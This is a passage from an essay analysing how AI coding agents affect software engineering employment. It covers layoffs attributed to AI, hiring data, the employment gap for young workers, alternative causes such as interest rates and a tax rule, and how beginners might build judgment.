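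This is a good argument that some people will remain, but it doesn't show how many. One engineer can be responsible for five times as much software if agents do most of the checking. The company that He and colleagues studied has already reduced human review without having to undo a larger share of changes.

### Layoffs that companies blamed on AI

Narayanan and Kapoor examined several well-known layoffs attributed to AI and found other likely causes each time. The payments company Block cut 4,000 jobs in February and credited AI, but it had more than tripled its staff during the pandemic and was under financial pressure. Snap cited AI when it cut about 1,000 jobs in April, after an investor had campaigned for lower costs. The press linked 3,000 job cuts at Intuit in May to AI, but the company's chief executive said "none of it had to do with AI".

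Surveys also suggest that AI already in use has caused only some of the job cuts attributed to it. In one, 59% of US hiring managers admitted to emphasising AI when they explained layoffs or hiring freezes because it sounded better than financial trouble. In another, of more than 1,000 executives, 21% had made large cuts in anticipation of AI, but only 2% had made them because of AI already in use. Rike and Buchanan (2026), in *AI Is Changing Who Gets Hired Before It Changes How People Work*, report that 32% of respondents to a McKinsey survey expected AI to shrink their workforce within a year, but only 14% in the next survey said it had.

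New York State asks companies to tick a box on their layoff notices if AI was a cause. By late May 2026 only one had done so, for 46 of about 25,000 workers. Companies have little reason to report this, so the true share of layoffs caused at least partly by AI is probably higher.

Layoffs are a poor measure of AI's effect, as Narayanan and Kapoor point out. A company that needs fewer engineers can stop replacing those who leave, which costs less than severance pay and keeps the people who know the system. AI can also lead to job cuts without taking over the work. *What is really happening to jobs?*, a review from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR), notes that some companies appear to cut staff to free up money for AI investments.

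### Voss's ten-year forecast

The developer Voss (2026), by contrast, forecasts in *We are all Product Engineers now* that agents will take over code review and maintenance first, then deployment and scaling. Voss agrees that agents are much worse at reviewing, testing, deploying and monitoring software than at writing it, but sees no structural reason they couldn't learn. People might still find out what customers want, define what counts as good, and make software pleasant to use, though Voss considers the last of these roles the least secure.

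The evidence so far partly supports both views. OpenAI's agents can usually monitor a training run without help, but they cannot usually write serving code without it. In both views, people still decide what is worth building.

If Voss is right, g could become very large, so the elasticity would matter even more. Voss assumes that the need for software has no upper limit, and writes that a reader who disagrees "probably" thinks the profession is doomed. Voss's evidence is that dentists, schools and government departments have poor websites because they can't afford better ones at current prices, and that developers are highly paid. But high pay shows only that developers are scarce relative to today's demand. A dentist might gladly pay $5,000 for a website that used to cost $10,000 and still want only one. Total demand for engineers could therefore fall even as nearly everyone gets better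 software.

### Openings, hires and employment

The newest hiring figures come from Rachitsky's *State of the tech job market* (November 2026), which combines job openings at more than 9,000 tech companies worldwide with records of US job changes. Tech Times UK's *Is the Entry-Level Tech Job Dying?* (2026) reports on US software listings, and *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) cites payroll data from Stanford's AI Index.

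| Measure | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Engineering openings at tech companies | +29% in 2024, +15% in 2025, +2.5% in the past year | Rachitsky |
| Software engineers hired in the US | 239,000 at the 2022 peak; 113,000 in the year to April 2026 | Rachitsky |
| US software listings | +15%, led by senior and AI-related roles | Tech Times UK |
| US developers aged 22–25 | Down nearly 20% since late 2022 | *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* |
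| Older developers in the same firms | +6–12% | *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* |

Openings for software engineers grew 15% by one count and 2.5% by another, which may mean that demand is moving outside the tech industry. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, most software engineers already work for companies that don't sell software.

Since January 2024, openings at tech companies worldwide have risen by 44%, while hires in the US have fallen by 17%. Rachitsky concludes that good engineers have become harder to find, but the two figures cover different regions. Companies may also be leaving positions open longer or advertising jobs they are in no hurry to fill.

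Hires can fall by half without employment falling, since many hires are engineers changing companies. US employment of software engineers was still growing when Narayanan and Kapoor wrote. They cite an estimate by Federal Reserve economists that it has grown about three percentage points a year more slowly since ChatGPT's release than it would have without AI, which would leave 8 or 9% fewer jobs after three years. The estimate leaves out self-employment, so engineers who started their own businesses could account for some of the gap.

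SIEPR also cites a study in which employment at companies that adopted AI grew by 10% over the next two years, mostly at those that spent the most on AI. Companies that are already growing can afford to spend more on it, so this is weak evidence that AI creates jobs.

### Fewer jobs for young workers

The decline is clearest among beginners. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen analysed US payroll records through June 2026 in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026). They found that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with less exposed occupations. A year earlier the gap was 15%. Experienced workers had no comparable gap, and the gap for young workers arose mainly because companies hired fewer of them.

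From November 2022, employment fell by about 11% in the exposed group and grew by about 10% in the other group. The 19% is the exposed group's decline relative to the other group (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81), not the share of its jobs that disappeared. It also covers many occupations besides software, and is separate from the drop of nearly 20% among young developers.

The investment firm SignalFire, cited by Voss, found that entry-level hiring had fallen by 65% at big tech companies since 2019, and by 75% at early-stage startups. In South Korea, where large companies used to recruit new engineers in yearly groups, entry-level jobs made up only 4.4% of IT postings, according to research cited in *Who Will Become the Next Senior?* (2026).

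Companies may not have singled out beginners, though. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) describes a rival analysis by Iscenko and Millet, which found that postings for junior and senior roles in exposed occupations fell roughly in parallel from spring 2022. A general hiring slowdown can still affect young workers most. For example, a company might have 100 developers aged 22 to 25, with 25 graduates each year replacing the 25 who turn 26. If it cuts all hiring by 20%, only 20 graduates join each year, and after four years the young group has shrunk to 80. The older group hardly changes, because most of its members already worked there.

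This could explain why young workers fell behind older ones. It doesn't explain why they also fell behind young people in other occupations, unless hiring in general slowed more in the exposed occupations.

### Interest rates, tax rules and the pandemic boom

Part of the decline had causes other than AI. Pallás (2026) points out in *Good Night, and Good Luck* that US software postings peaked before ChatGPT was released. The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before the release, which made it more expensive for companies to borrow and expand. Tech companies had also hired far more people during the pandemic than they later needed.

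A US tax change in 2022 also required companies to spread the deduction for software development costs over five years, or 15 for work done abroad, instead of taking it all in the year they paid. A startup that earned $1 million and spent it all on developers in the US could deduct only $100,000 in the first year, so it owed tax on the other $900,000 even though it had no money left. Congress restored the full deduction for domestic work in July 2025, so the rule is a poor explanation for a gap that has kept growing since.

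The timing helps separate these causes from AI. In *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (February 2026), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen controlled for changes in each company's overall employment, which should remove much of the effect of a general hiring freeze. With this control, the decline among young workers became significant only in 2024. They also found that the occupations most exposed to AI are on average less sensitive to interest rates. In the August update, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the gap kept widening long after rates had peaked. It remains when they exclude technology firms and computer occupations, where the tax change and the pandemic correction probably mattered most.

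They still don't claim to have shown that AI caused the gap. The gap shrinks when they account for education, some of the trends began before people used AI widely, and the gap is larger in their payroll data than in national surveys. The estimates with company controls have also become more sensitive to the choice of method. AI probably had little to do with the first fall in software hiring in 2022 and 2023. It has probably caused some of the weak demand for beginners since 2024, but nobody has reliably measured how much.

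### The missing white-collar jobs

A November 2026 report from the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and the group RAISE US makes a similar argument about office work as a whole. Irwin and Brown (2026) explain in *1m+ missing jobs* that the US has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than it would have if growth had continued at its 2005–2019 pace. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The report says the missing workers are "not being hired in the first place", which fits the payroll data.

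In *Three Million Missing Jobs*, Levanon, the institute's chief economist, argues that the right comparison is with a world without generative AI. The 2005–2019 trend only roughly approximates that world because it also leaves out the pandemic and the higher interest rates that followed, both of which the report names as possible causes of the gap. The size of the gap depends heavily on which jobs count as white-collar, since Levanon's earlier figure for five office industries was twice as large. Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026) notes that these industries began losing jobs long before the recent advances in AI.

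The report covers all office work, so it can't show how many of the missing jobs were in software. It also shows a smaller drop for beginners than the figures from tech companies do. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of job postings in the year to June 2026 was 3% to 8% below its 2021–2026 average. If 20 of every 100 postings were normally entry-level, about 18 or 19 would be now.

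### What employers are hiring for

If deciding what to build is becoming a larger part of the work, companies should be hiring more people to do it. Product managers, who decide what a product should do and for whom, are the closest match in the job data. Rachitsky reports that their openings have risen by 75% since March 2023 and that their share of hiring in five core tech roles grew from 16% in 2021 to 21%. No other core role gained share. But the number of product managers hired has been roughly flat, so their share grew mostly because hiring in the other roles fell.

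Engineers may be taking on some of this work too. In SignalFire's data, engineering grew from 46% to 55% of tech hiring. This seems to contradict Rachitsky, probably because the two count different companies and jobs. Voss expects the roles to merge into a "product engineer" who works out what people want and directs agents to build it.

Demand for designers is at a record low, according to Rachitsky, although their job is largely to understand how people use a product. This fits poorly with the idea that companies now pay more for judgment about users. Perhaps agents can already produce acceptable screens, or companies expect product managers to do designers' work as well.

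The evidence on experience is stronger. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that young workers lost jobs in occupations that rely on codified knowledge, which people can learn from textbooks and written procedures. Experienced workers gained jobs in occupations that rely on tacit knowledge, which comes from practice, mentors and repeated exposure to real situations. In software, a language's syntax is codified knowledge, while knowing that a payment company sometimes cancels refunds is often tacit.

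The move away from pure coding began before AI coding agents. In US statistics, programmers, who mainly write code, have been a separate category from software engineers for more than 20 years. Narayanan and Kapoor note that the number of programmers has been shrinking and that programmers earn much less than software engineers.

Job data contain little about specification, system design or verification as separate skills. *AI is breaking the career ladder. We need a career lattice* (Greathouse, 2026) cites a survey in which more than a third of entry-level jobs required AI skills, nearly three times the share in fall 2025. "AI skills" could mean anything from typing requests into a chatbot to designing tests for an agent. The future value of system design skills is especially uncertain, because Narayanan and Kapoor put design in the layer of work that agents are compressing. Knowing how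 to check an agent's design may stay valuable longer than knowing how to create a new one.

### How beginners could learn judgment

Junior developers used to get small, well-specified tasks. In Voss's description, they wrote mediocre code, a senior developer corrected it, and over about ten years they developed enough judgment to become seniors. Agents now do those tasks. One developer interviewed for *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026) said companies demand more of applicants because AI writes the code juniors used to write.

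*The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* argues that teaching beginners to write specifications instead of code wouldn't work, because a precise specification requires an understanding of code, architecture and how systems behave. Beginners should therefore learn both skills together from the start. The trials in which people learned less when an assistant did the work for them also suggest that beginners need to do some of it by hand.

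At the theatre, a beginner could write acceptance criteria for refunds before seeing the agent's version, then compare the two. The beginner might then plant a fault in the code, predict which test will catch it, and run the tests to check. After the release, the beginner could spend a month answering customers' complaints and trace each one to a decision in the specification or the design. Handling complaints would provide some of the real situations from which people gain tacit knowledge, and build the domain expertise that helped people in Anthropic's Claude Code sessions. No study has yet followed beginners trained this way long enough to see whether they become good senior engineers.

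The best balance depends on what agents will be able to do when today's beginners are experienced. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* estimates that someone who started in 2025 wouldn't do senior architectural work until 2030–2035. If agents have taken over most of that work by then, as Voss expects, time spent with customers will have been more useful than time spent on code. If they haven't, companies will need people who understand whole systems, but they are now hiring few of the beginners who could learn to.

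An individual company has a weak incentive to train beginners. Suppose training one costs $80,000 and half of them leave for a competitor soon afterwards. The company then pays $160,000 for each engineer it keeps, and it may be cheaper to offer a higher salary to an engineer trained elsewhere. If most companies do that, too few beginners will become senior engineers, and the shortage will become visible only years later.
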